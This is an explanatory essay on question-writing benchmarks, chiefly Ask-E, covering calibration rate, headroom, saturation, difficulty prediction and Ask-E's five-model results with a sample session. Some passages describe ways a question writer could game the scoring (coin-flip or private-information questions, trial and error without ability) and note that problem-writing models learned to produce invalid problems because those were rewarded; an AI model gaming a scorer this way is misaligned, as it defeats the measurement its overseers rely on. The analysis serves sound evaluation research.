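# Question writing as a test of AI capability: what calibration rates and benchmark headroom show about a model's general ability

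## What are calibration rate and headroom, and why ask models to write questions?

A question-writing benchmark scores a language model on the questions it writes instead of the answers it gives. Research groups published several such tests in 2026. In one of them, Ask-E, the model must write a mathematics question that one given model can solve and another cannot. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASK-E* that success at this task rises with a model's general ability, and that today's low scores leave plenty of room to measure better models. Both arguments rely on a few ideas from the theory of testing.

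### How a benchmark tells models apart

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Each model answers every question, a program or a judge marks the answers, and the model's score is the share it got right. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes the result as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. In the simplest case, a cell is 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if not. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the table has 48 rows and 12,257 columns.

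Only questions that some models solve and others fail help show which model is better. If all 48 models solve a question, every total rises by one mark and the gaps between models stay the same. The gaps also stay the same if all 48 fail. Pratt and colleagues give the example of guessing a number between one and a million, which is hard, but models fail it whatever their skill.

The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, makes this a matter of degree. It gives each solver (a model that answers questions) one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, on the same scale, and only the difference between the two counts:

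P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

On a question of difficulty 1, a solver of ability 0 has a 27% chance of a correct answer and a solver of ability 2 has a 73% chance, a gap of 46 points. At difficulty -3 the chances are 95% and 99%, and at difficulty 5 they are about 1% and 5%. At both of these difficulties the gap is only about four points, so it would take a great many such questions to tell the two solvers apart. The Rasch model also treats a question as equally difficult for every solver, so it doesn't account for the uneven knowledge of real models, which may cause a solver that is stronger overall to fail a question on graph theory.

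### Saturation

As models improve, there are more benchmark questions that all of them answer correctly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are that close but not near the limit, the paper calls this stagnation, because the scores of a later generation of models may spread out again.

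OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores for six recent models from three companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The scores range from 92.6% to 96.0%, and the first and fifth are 2.3 points apart. With 198 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.2 points, so the gap would have to be nearly twice as large to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

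Akhtar and colleagues turn this comparison into an index. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, call the result R, and compute exp(-R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. The formula gives 0.93 for the GPQA scores above, which are newer than the study. That value falls in the range the study labels "very high". Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

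That count is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the formula treats the number of questions. The formula uses the square root of that number to stop a few huge test sets from dominating the results, so GPQA's 198 questions count as 14. With the full 198, the same GPQA scores give 0.34, which is only "moderate". When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The order is therefore a firmer finding than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are worn out.

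Saturation isn't a flaw if the models have mastered the task, but it makes the next model harder to measure. Obvious remedies, such as keeping the questions secret, help less than one would hope. In the same study, benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were secret. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as were those written by experts.

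### Ceiling, floor and headroom

The ceiling of a test is the highest score a perfect participant could reach. The floor is the score a participant can reach without the skill under test; with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Headroom is the gap between the best score so far and the ceiling.

The ceiling is hard to determine because nobody observes it. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, in effect put it at 100%. They define a benchmark's difficulty as 1 minus the best accuracy that any model has reached, and want that number to be large enough to track future progress. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which makes the headroom zero by definition. The true ceiling can lie anywhere between the two. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, many of the tasks that models often failed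 had checks that rejected correct solutions, so even a perfect programmer would have lost marks. This is a scoring artefact, meaning a feature of the grading or test conditions that changes the score without changing the ability measured. It made the headroom look larger than it was.

Headroom also differs from how well a benchmark separates models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reports 97.6% on it for GPT-6 Astra and between 73.2% and 87.8% for four other models. The tier therefore has almost no room left to measure a better model, but the current models' scores still span 24.4 points.

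*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Measured against a perfect score, that leaves 97 points of headroom, but the test cannot rank the four systems that scored 0%, and nobody knows how many of the problems can be settled at all. A low top score shows room for progress only if the highest achievable score is well above it, and that room is useful only if better models would raise the score by enough to detect.

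### Letting models write the test

Writing hard questions by hand has become slow and expensive. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) notes that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, offered a $500,000 prize pool for submissions. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that human comparison runs for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. It adds that models may saturate such a benchmark before its makers finish it.

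Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in a May 2026 newsletter, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, that designers of reasoning tests must give up text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading or the superiority of human experts. Designers who let a language model write the questions give up only the superiority of human experts.

AutoBencher was an early system of this kind. GPT-4 proposes topics and writes questions on each, using material that the tested models do not see, such as Wikipedia articles or Python mathematics libraries. A candidate model answers the questions, and GPT-4 uses the resulting accuracies to look for harder topics in the next round. The system finally favours question sets that are difficult, produce widely spread scores and rank the models differently from existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that models made 22% more errors on these questions than on existing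 benchmarks.

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes another approach, a system called CHASE that builds hard problems out of easy ones. For mathematics, a model starts with a school problem whose answer might be that Jack has 4 pens. It then adds a sentence that uses this answer without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack", and asks how many pens Jill has. The model repeats this step until the problem is up to eight steps deep, while other models check each addition. The best of 15 models from the 2024 generation solved 65.4% of the resulting problems.

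Selection explains only part of that low score. Patel and colleagues threw out roughly three quarters of the problems that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, could solve. But when they applied the same filter to problems from a simpler prompting method, three leading models still scored between 82% and 89%.

AutoBencher and CHASE grade only the models that answer the questions and treat the model that writes them as a tool. Pratt and colleagues overstate the limits of this approach when they object that such a tool can only test models weaker than itself, because it has to produce the answers as well as the questions. Li and colleagues saw the same limit and used the extra material to get around it. In the document-reading part of CHASE, GPT-4o wrote the questions but answered only 55.3% of them correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 63.2% correctly. The objection is stronger when a model writes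 both questions and answers without reference material or step-by-step checks.

### Scoring the question writer

Ask-E has the model under test write questions instead of answering them, and uses the solvers' answers to measure its ability. Papers in this area call this model the asker, proposer, author or benchmarker. Here, "question writer" covers all of these terms.

In each Ask-E session, two models called boundary solvers mark the lower and upper edges of a target difficulty. A question is calibrated if exactly one boundary solver answers it correctly, judged against the answer of another model, the cross-check solver. The calibration rate is the share of sessions in which the question writer produces a calibrated question. In the table of ones and zeros, a calibrated question is a column with one 1 and one 0, the smallest column that carries any information. The target needs two solvers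 because with only one, a question writer could succeed with a trivially easy or hopelessly hard question, which takes no skill to write.

The calibration rate is the share of questions whose difficulty falls between the abilities of two solvers. It does not measure calibration in the sense used in most writing on machine learning, where a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Such a model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%.

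### The duel of 1535

People judged mathematicians by their questions long before anyone tested machines this way. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a public contest in which each man set problems for the other. Fior had learned from his teacher, Scipione del Ferro, how to solve one type of cubic equation, and boasted that nobody else could. Tartaglia had found the method independently. He quickly solved Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

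Henniger and Poesia modeled The Token Games, in which two language models set each other puzzles, on this duel. They like that onlookers could check a solution without following the reasoning behind it. They also like that the contest could never saturate, because an author could make a problem as hard as they wanted, provided they could solve it themselves. *MathDuels* (2026) uses the same two-sided form, scoring models as both authors and solvers of mathematical problems.

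The story also shows that a hard question can come from a secret as easily as from broad ability. Fior was confident because his teacher had given him a single formula. He might well have beaten an opponent who didn't know it, and the public would have thought he was the better mathematician. Duels also differ from Ask-E in how hard a question should be. A duellist does best with the hardest problem he can still solve himself, but in Ask-E a question that is too hard for both boundary solvers fails, as does one that is too easy.

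### The two claims

Pratt and colleagues tested five question writers, whose calibration rates ran from 25.2% to 44.9%, and drew two conclusions.

The first claim is that the calibration rate follows general ability. The usual check is a rank correlation, which compares how two tests order the same models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Spearman's version, rho, is 1 when the orders match and -1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, rho = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models keep their order except that two neighbours swap places, rho is 0.9. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 94% between MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, and an earlier benchmark called ARC. They count this against MMLU because a test that repeats a known ranking adds little, whereas agreement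 with known rankings is supposed to count in Ask-E's favour.

Ask-E needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a "reasoning" test that requires only the recall of facts. Such a test could still rank models in a sensible order if the models that reason well also know more. A high rank correlation is therefore evidence for construct validity but cannot establish it alone.

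The second claim is that, with the best model below 50%, Ask-E has ample headroom to measure future progress. This holds if a perfect question writer could score far above 45% and better models would get closer to a perfect writer's score.

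## Does writing a question at a set difficulty take more ability than answering it?

Pratt and colleagues base their first claim partly on the scores of five models, but they also argue that the calibration rate must rise with ability, because a model that consistently writes questions at a given level must have ability beyond that level. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *AutoCode*, which describes a system that writes problems for programming contests. They argue that setting a problem involves every challenge of solving it, and more. If they are right, a high calibration rate is itself proof of ability, and the correlation only confirms it.

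The argument has four steps:

1. A writer that reliably produces questions which one solver answers and another fails must know how hard its questions are.
2. To know how hard a question is, the writer must understand the route from the question to its answer.
3. A writer that understands the route could answer the question itself.
4. A calibrated question is too hard for one of the two solvers. The writer can therefore answer questions that the weaker solver cannot, so it has more ability than the weaker solver.

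The word "reliably" matters in step 1 because any writer will sometimes hit the target by luck. The conclusion is a little weaker than the one Pratt and colleagues draw. Suppose the solvers have abilities of 0 and 2 on the Rasch scale. A writer of ability 1 could answer most questions of difficulty 0.5, which is between the solvers' abilities, so the four steps don't show that the writer is more able than the stronger solver. This makes little difference when the two solvers have similar abilities.

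### Why the target needs two solvers

The argument fails when there is only one solver, because the writer needs only a question that is easy enough or hard enough for that solver. A child who has just learned to add can tell that her classmate Tom won't be able to multiply two 40-digit numbers in his head, even though she can't multiply yet.

Now suppose she needs a question that Tom gets right and Anna gets wrong. The 40-digit multiplication is too hard for both of them, and 1 + 1 is too easy. Pratt and colleagues argue that to find a question in between, she has to judge how hard it is, which means understanding what it takes to solve it.

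The second solver rules out the trivial strategies, but the child still doesn't need to understand the solution. The child could instead try a few multiplications of different lengths on Tom and Anna and see what happens. Step 2 is therefore the weakest part of the argument, although step 3 has exceptions too.

### Hidden keys and private information

A writer can pick two prime numbers, say 83 and 97, multiply them, and ask for the prime factors of 8,051. The writer starts from the answer, while a solver has to search for it. With primes of 500 digits each, the writer still does only one multiplication, but today's computers can't factor the product. This is an exception to step 3 because the writer can give the answer and show that it is right, but could not have found it from the question alone. Cryptographic puzzles of this kind are also an issue in The Token Games.

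In a milder case, AutoCode has a model start from an existing programming problem and write a new variant, along with an efficient solution and a slow one that tries every possibility. The system keeps the problem only if both solutions give the same output on all the test cases. Zhou and colleagues found that models can use this method to write solvable problems that they cannot solve themselves, which is evidence against the view that writing a problem takes all the abilities needed to solve it.

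Hidden keys are less useful in Ask-E than in a duel. The writer's own answer doesn't affect the score, and both the cross-check solver and one of the boundary solvers have to find the answer without the key. A question that asks for the factors of the product of two 500-digit primes would therefore count as too hard. A writer that can multiply but not factor could still separate two solvers by using smaller numbers, provided it found the right number of digits.

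Another trick is to ask about private information. Asking "What number am I thinking of?" takes no skill, and two solvers' results would differ only by chance. Pratt and colleagues discuss a version in which the writer tells the solvers to flip a coin. To guard against such questions, they have the cross-check solver answer every final question three times, and a session can succeed only if the three answers agree.

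If every model called heads half the time, this defence would limit the trick to 12.5% of sessions, about half the rate of the lowest-scoring question writer. The three answers would agree in a quarter of sessions, and exactly one boundary solver would match them in half of those. The defence would be much weaker if the cross-check solver always called heads while the boundary solvers varied. The trick would then work in 50% of sessions, more than the best question writer achieved. Pratt and colleagues saw no such behaviour, though they accept that subtler tricks remain possible.

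### Adjustable questions

Many questions get harder as a quantity in them grows, such as the length of a list or the number of digits. A writer that knows this can reach a set difficulty by trial and error.

Take an illustrative case. A writer that cannot multiply asks two solvers for the product of two random numbers, and it can choose any length from 1 to 16 digits. The weaker solver gets the answer right up to 5 digits and the stronger solver up to 9. The writer doesn't know these limits, and it can't tell whether an answer is right, but it can see whether the two answers match. Two correct answers always match, and two wrong answers to a long multiplication almost never do. The shortest length at which the answers differ is therefore the first length that the weaker solver fails. The writer finds it by halving the range:

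| Trial | Digits | Do the answers match? | Where the first mismatch can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | No | 1 to 8 digits |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 5 to 8 digits |
| 3 | 6 | No | 5 or 6 digits |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | 6 digits |

The writer then asks for the product of two six-digit numbers. The stronger solver gets it right and the weaker one gets it wrong, so the question is calibrated. A binary search can pick one length out of 16 in four steps, and Ask-E allows four trial questions before the final one.

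Pratt and colleagues describe a method close to this one. They imagine a teacher who wants an exam question of a certain difficulty. The teacher could solve the question and check that some of the class got the same answer while the rest gave scattered answers. Or the teacher could leave it unsolved and check only that some of the class agreed on an answer while the rest scattered. They argue that the second way needs essentially the same skill as the first. But the writer in the multiplication example uses the second way and has no skill at multiplication.

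In some respects, the example makes the writer's task unrealistically easy. Real solvers don't have sharp limits, so a writer that tries each length only once will sometimes misjudge a solver that gets 70% of six-digit products right. The method also fails if the two solvers are equally good at multiplication and differ in, say, geometry.

Even so, something like it happens in the sample session that Pratt and colleagues print. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, and the boundary solvers were a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Gemini's third trial question was how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C do not contain "AB". The Qwen model correctly answered 2,584 and the Mistral model answered 1,393. Gemini's final question kept the wording, added the letter D and cut the length to six. Again, only the Qwen model was right, answering 2,911 to the Mistral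 model's 2,397.

Gemini had thus changed two numbers in a question that had already worked, and Ask-E's rules would have let it repeat the trial question unchanged. But Gemini also worked out the answer in its private draft, by two different methods. It clearly had the ability that is necessary according to the argument, but the scoring did not require it.

### Hitting a target by measurement

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used trial and error on a much larger scale to build *NOLLI*, a set of 7,500 English and Korean puzzles of 15 types, including Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper. A program generates the puzzles and checks that each has exactly one solution. The researchers chose settings that might affect the difficulty, generated 100 puzzles, gave them to one model (Gemini 3 Flash), and adjusted the settings until its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the target, which was 75%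 for easy puzzles, 50% for medium and 25% for hard. The targets are two-sided even though there is only one solver, because a set of puzzles misses its target if the model solves too many or too few.

Of the 75 sets, 72 were within the margin. The three misses were all Korean sets that reused settings tuned on the English version. Choi and colleagues then generated new puzzles for 24 sets with the same settings. Accuracy stayed within the margin for 20 of them, and the other four missed by at most 7 points. The difficulty order also held fairly well for other models. Excluding three models that solved almost nothing, accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard in 85% of model-task combinations.

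This result would have been hard to reach just by thinking about the puzzles. In 7 of the 15 types, the hard puzzles are no larger than the easy ones, so a designer who equated size with difficulty would have misjudged them. The lazy writer in the multiplication example, who relied on longer numbers being harder, could make the same mistake. NOLLI's designers could cope with such surprises because they had 100 answers for every adjustment. They also wrote the generators and decided which settings to vary, and both tasks take some understanding of the puzzles.

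In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of 217,268 questions from 22 existing datasets, based on 172 models' answers. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a question's difficulty from a numerical representation of its text, without producing an answer.

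The question generator is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It receives a description of a dataset and a target difficulty. In training, its reward increased as the predicted difficulty of its question got closer to the target. Once trained, it writes 64 candidate questions, and the predictor picks the one closest to the target. The average distance from the target was 0.12 on the training set and 0.15 on the test set. These distances are very small on the Rasch scale, where a solver with a 50% chance of answering a question at the target difficulty would have a 46% chance on one that is 0.15 harder.

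However, these distances are between the target difficulty and the predictor's estimate. The predictor trained the generator, chose among its candidates and then scored the result, so the 0.15 doesn't reflect the predictor's own errors. Truong and colleagues also gave 2,000 generated questions to 35 models. For the eight models held back for testing, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the original ones. This suggests that the new questions measure roughly the same thing as the old ones, but it doesn't show how many of them had their target difficulty. The questions were also in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety test that a model passes by refusing harmful requests, so writing them didn't require understanding a solution.

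*Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests whether training on measured question difficulties lets models write questions at a requested difficulty. The researchers had 77 question-answering systems answer the trained models' questions, which got harder as the requested difficulty rose. When the researchers instead put a few examples of easy, medium and hard questions in a language model's prompt, the requested difficulty had no correlation with the actual difficulty.

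Together, these systems are good evidence against step 2 as a general rule. People and programs can set difficulty by measuring it or by learning from earlier measurements. It is less clear whether a model can do so in a single Ask-E session, with no special training and four trial questions. Being able to predict which questions a solver will fail would help the model a great deal in that session.

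### Can models predict what others will get wrong?

Most research on this topic concerns school and professional exams, where test makers want to know how hard a question is before any student sees it.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could estimate the share of pupils who answered a mathematics question correctly. It used 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, for which the true figures are public. The correlation between the models' estimates and the true figures was close to zero, between -0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did no better. Yet the ten models could answer between 56% and 93% of the questions themselves, so being able to solve a question did not mean they could estimate how hard pupils would find it.

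Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, ran a broader test with 21 models and four sets of exam questions, covering medicine, English reading and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They gave the models the correct answers and asked them only to estimate the difficulty. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty for real students, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-5 (0.44 against 0.34), although it answered fewer of the questions correctly (91% against 95%). Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not reliably better at estimating difficulty.

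Their own figures support a more moderate conclusion, that ability seems to help a model estimate difficulty up to a point and then stop helping. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between how many questions a model answers correctly and how well it estimates their difficulty is about 0.86, calculated from the published averages. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, answered 43% of the questions correctly, and its difficulty estimates were almost worthless (0.04). But among the nine models that answered more than 90% correctly, the correlation is only 0.18, which is hardly distinguishable from zero in so small a group.

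There is also some evidence that a model can predict how difficult a question is without being able to answer it. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment on the same kind of medical licensing questions. None of the models tested, including the large ones, predicted difficulty better than a pair of fine-tuned BERT models, a small type of language model from 2018 that would be unlikely to pass a medical exam. However, the typical error was still 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.3, so all the models may have predicted poorly.

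Acquaye and colleagues got far better results when they had models play pupils instead of asking them to estimate difficulty. A model answered each question 300 times, playing pupils at four levels from "below basic" to "advanced", and the researchers counted the correct answers. When they combined three of Google's Gemma models, the correlation with real pupils' results was 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. This method again measures difficulty instead of judging it, but uses simulated pupils.

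Acquaye and colleagues also found that models with weaker mathematics often made better pupils. Gemma 2 9B, which answers 72% of the questions correctly, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Llama 3.3 70B, which answers 92% correctly, did relatively poorly. But Gemma's result may be due more to other features of the model than to its weaker mathematics, since a small Qwen model that answers 93% correctly did better as a class of pupils than a Llama model that answers 81%.

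Strong models seem to have trouble imitating weak students. When Li, Chen and colleagues told models to answer as a student with a poor grasp of the subject, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Quesen (2026), in *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, found something similar with written answers to reading questions. A model she had trained on real students' work still cited evidence from the text in 70 to 100% of the answers meant to come from students of limited ability. She points out that this makes questions look easier than they are.

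A question writer with this bias would tend to write questions that are too hard, but the weaker question writers in Ask-E mostly write ones that are too easy. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the student studies. Ask-E's solvers are language models, and the questions they find hard may be quite different from the ones a twelve-year-old finds hard.

Less is known about how well models predict the mistakes of other models. Li, Chen and colleagues checked whether models rated the questions they got wrong as harder than those they got right. If you pick one question of each kind, the average model rated the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for GPT-5 was 67%. But the study asked models how hard the questions were for students, so it is a weak test of whether a model can foresee its own errors.

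*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. Neither model was better at judging its own answers than the other model's. Qwen was the better judge overall, which the researchers attributed to its greater knowledge of the right answers. The models could see the answers they were judging, as an Ask-E writer can after each trial question.

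A model's internal state may also contain more information about a question's difficulty than the model's stated estimates do. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's internal state to estimate how hard a question is for that model, after it has read the question but before it starts to answer. The estimate is still about the model itself, while an Ask-E writer has to make predictions about two other models.

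### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of the argument can accept most of this and still say that Ask-E is hard to pass without ability. The multiplication trick works only if the writer has found a type of question where the two solvers differ. Ask-E has 190 pairs of solvers, some of them close in ability, and the writer has four trials to find both the type of question and the right level. A writer that can solve its own questions has an advantage because it can determine which solver was right and where the other went wrong. In the multiplication example, the eight-digit question in the first trial was already calibrated, but the writer couldn't determine that because two wrong answers would have looked the same.

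Pratt and colleagues also found that Gemini's calibration rate drops from 44.9% to 16.3% without trial questions, which shows that it adapts to the pair it is given. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Gemini writes the same sort of question every time. We can't tell from this whether Gemini adapts by understanding the solvers' mistakes or by trial and error, because both need the trial questions.

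These replies weaken the claim that a good question writer must have ability to the claim that it probably does, since ability is the easiest way to write good questions under Ask-E's conditions. How likely this is depends on how well a writer could do without ability. One could find out by replacing the question writer with a simple program that has a list of adjustable questions and a rule for halving the range. Pratt and colleagues tested a writer without trial questions, but they report no test with such a program.

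### Good writers must be able, but must able models write well?

Even if all four steps were sound, they would show only that a model needs ability to write good questions. A model could have that ability and still write poor ones. Writing a good sonnet in French requires knowing French, for example, but most French speakers can't write one.

Ask-E depends on both claims. If only the first holds, a high calibration rate is good evidence of ability, but a low one could come from a weak model or from a strong model that is bad at judging what others find difficult. A ranking by calibration rate could then put a stronger model below a weaker one. The headroom above 45% would also be in doubt, because more able models would not necessarily score higher.

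*Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) offers some evidence for the second claim. It reports that larger or more capable models tend to write substantially harder problems from the same prompts. Harder problems aren't necessarily closer to the target difficulty, but this tendency should help in Ask-E, where weak writers mostly fail by writing questions that are too easy.

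Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that language models are strong at solving mathematical problems but struggle to write new ones that are both valid and challenging. In earlier training schemes, where one model writes problems and another solves them, the writer often learned to produce invalid problems because these were rewarded too. Lai and colleagues had to add an independent verifier so that the writer's reward depends on validity as well as difficulty. Teaching shows signs of the same gap. According to *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), earlier comparisons with real results suggest that students sometimes score lower on questions written by language models, even when experts have reviewed those questions favourably.

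The exam results of Li, Chen and colleagues suggest how both views could be partly right. In their data, ability correlates with better judgement of difficulty across the whole range of models, but hardly at all among the best ones. If question writing follows the same pattern, the calibration rate will separate weak models from strong ones but will not distinguish well between the strongest, the models a benchmark with headroom is supposed to measure.

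## How does Ask-E measure calibration, and what did its five models score?

Pratt and colleagues put each question writer through 1,900 sessions of Ask-E, which all follow the same steps.

### A session, step by step

A session starts with a pair of boundary solvers from a set of 20. Seventeen are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three are Google's Gemini Flash models, whose parameter counts aren't public. The 20 solvers make 190 possible pairs, and each writer is tested ten times with each pair. Solvers with an extended reasoning setting run with it off or low.

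The writer's instructions call for a question with a single short answer, such as a number, and identify the two solvers only as Model 1 and Model 2.

The writer then asks four trial questions, one at a time. In each reply it reasons about the results so far, drafts a question with a full solution, and copies out the question. The program sends only the question to the solvers, cutting it off after 200 words. Each solver returns an answer and a summary of its reasoning. Nobody tells the writer which answer is right. The solvers see each question in isolation, so they can't learn from earlier ones.

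After the fourth trial, the writer produces its final question, and its part in the session is over. Both boundary solvers answer the question, and the cross-check solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers it three separate times. A program compares the answers. When it finds a mismatch, a language model checks whether the two answers differ only in form, like "1" and "x = 1". There are five possible outcomes:

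- **Calibrated:** exactly one boundary solver matches the cross-check answer.
- **Too easy:** both boundary solvers match it.
- **Too hard:** neither boundary solver matches it.
- **No question:** the program can't find a question in the writer's last reply, for example because the writer ran out of space.
- **Bad cross-check:** the three cross-check answers disagree. This happened in at most 1% of any writer's sessions.

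Either boundary solver can be the one that answers correctly. Pratt and colleagues didn't require it to be the stronger solver, because they would then have needed a trusted ranking of the solvers.

### The "AB" session

Here is the whole of the sample session in which Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about strings without "AB":

| Question | Mistral, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Correct answer |
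|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1: the remainder when 2023^2023 is divided by 100 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Trial 2: the tenth term of a sequence that starts 1, 2, where each new term is the last term squared, plus 1, divided by the term before it | 4,181 | 4,181 | 4,181 |
| Trial 3: the number of eight-letter strings of A, B and C without "AB" | 1,393 | 2,584 | 2,584 |
| Trial 4: the expected number of rolls of a die until two sixes in a row | 42 | 42 | 42 |
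| Final question: the number of six-letter strings of A, B, C and D without "AB" | 2,397 | 2,911 | 2,911 |

Any of the four letters can be added to a valid string, except that B can't come right after A. Adding A is always allowed, so there are as many valid strings ending in A as there are valid strings one letter shorter. Each count is therefore four times the previous count minus the one before that. Starting from 1 for the empty string and 4 for single letters, this gives 15, 56, 209, 780 and 2,911 for lengths two to six.

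Gemini's four trial questions came from four different areas of mathematics, and only one separated the solvers, so its final question depended on a single failure repeating itself. In its private notes, Gemini guessed that the Mistral model had set up the counting procedure wrongly. This is plausible, because the Mistral model's answer of 1,393 is exactly the number of eight-letter strings with neither "AB" nor "BA", so it may have excluded both. But the same mistake would have produced 2,258 on the final question, and the model answered 2,397. Gemini seems to have found a type of question on which the Mistral model is unreliable rather than a specific misconception.

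The pair in this example is also among the easier ones, because the two solvers differ so much in size.

### Three levels

Chance alone can move a rate by a point or two, even with 1,900 sessions. The standard error, the typical size of this movement, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and n sessions. For Qwen3.5-27B it is √(0.374 × 0.626 / 1,900), or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two writers is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As with the GPQA scores, the gap has to be about twice its standard error to be significant.

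The rates in the table below come from Pratt and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those rates. Gaps and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Question writer | Calibration rate | Gap to the next writer | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
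| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% | 10.0 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% | | | |

Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro are tied. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are two points apart, but two equally good writers would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in six. The results therefore support grouping the models into about three levels, near 45%, 37% and 26%, rather than ranking them from one to five.

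In an earlier version of the paper, Pratt and colleagues used one cross-check answer instead of three, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-27B, at 37.8% to 37.6%. The change in grading was therefore enough to swap the middle two models. Every rate in the earlier version was 0.2 to 0.9 points higher. The bottom two models kept their order, at 28.1% and 25.6%, but this is weak evidence for that order because both versions may use the same sessions.

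The formula treats the sessions as independent draws with the same chance of success. But some pairs are much easier than others, and every writer faced the same pairs, so the formula somewhat overstates the noise. If the rates varied very widely between pairs, the gap between the bottom two writers could be significant for these solvers. Even then, the order might not hold for different solvers, since Ask-E has only 20 and uses each in 19 pairs.

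### Why writers miss

Most miscalibrated questions are too easy. In the earlier version, 44% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions were too easy, as were 47% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 51% of Qwen3.5-27B's, 63% of Qwen3.5-4B's and 71% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's. Questions that were too hard were much less common, at 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro also produced no question in about 8% of its sessions, which may have kept it from a clear second place.

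This makes it hard to tell whether a writer scores well because it judges each pair accurately or because its questions are usually harder than those of other writers. Pratt and colleagues checked this in two ways, once without trial questions and once with an easy and a hard target.

### What the trial questions contribute

Pratt and colleagues got the 16.3% rate without trial questions by having Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions from the task description alone and grading each one against all 190 pairs. The question was too easy in 81.7% of these cases. They conclude that most of Gemini's usual score comes from fitting the final question to the pair rather than from writing questions that are hard in general.

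The drop may have another cause. From the trial questions, Gemini can learn about the pair in front of it, but also roughly how strong Ask-E's solvers are, which the task description leaves out. Without them, Gemini wrote questions that were far too easy. Adding half of the calibrated outcomes to the too-easy ones gives an average solver accuracy of about 90%, so 18 of the 20 solvers could answer a typical question.

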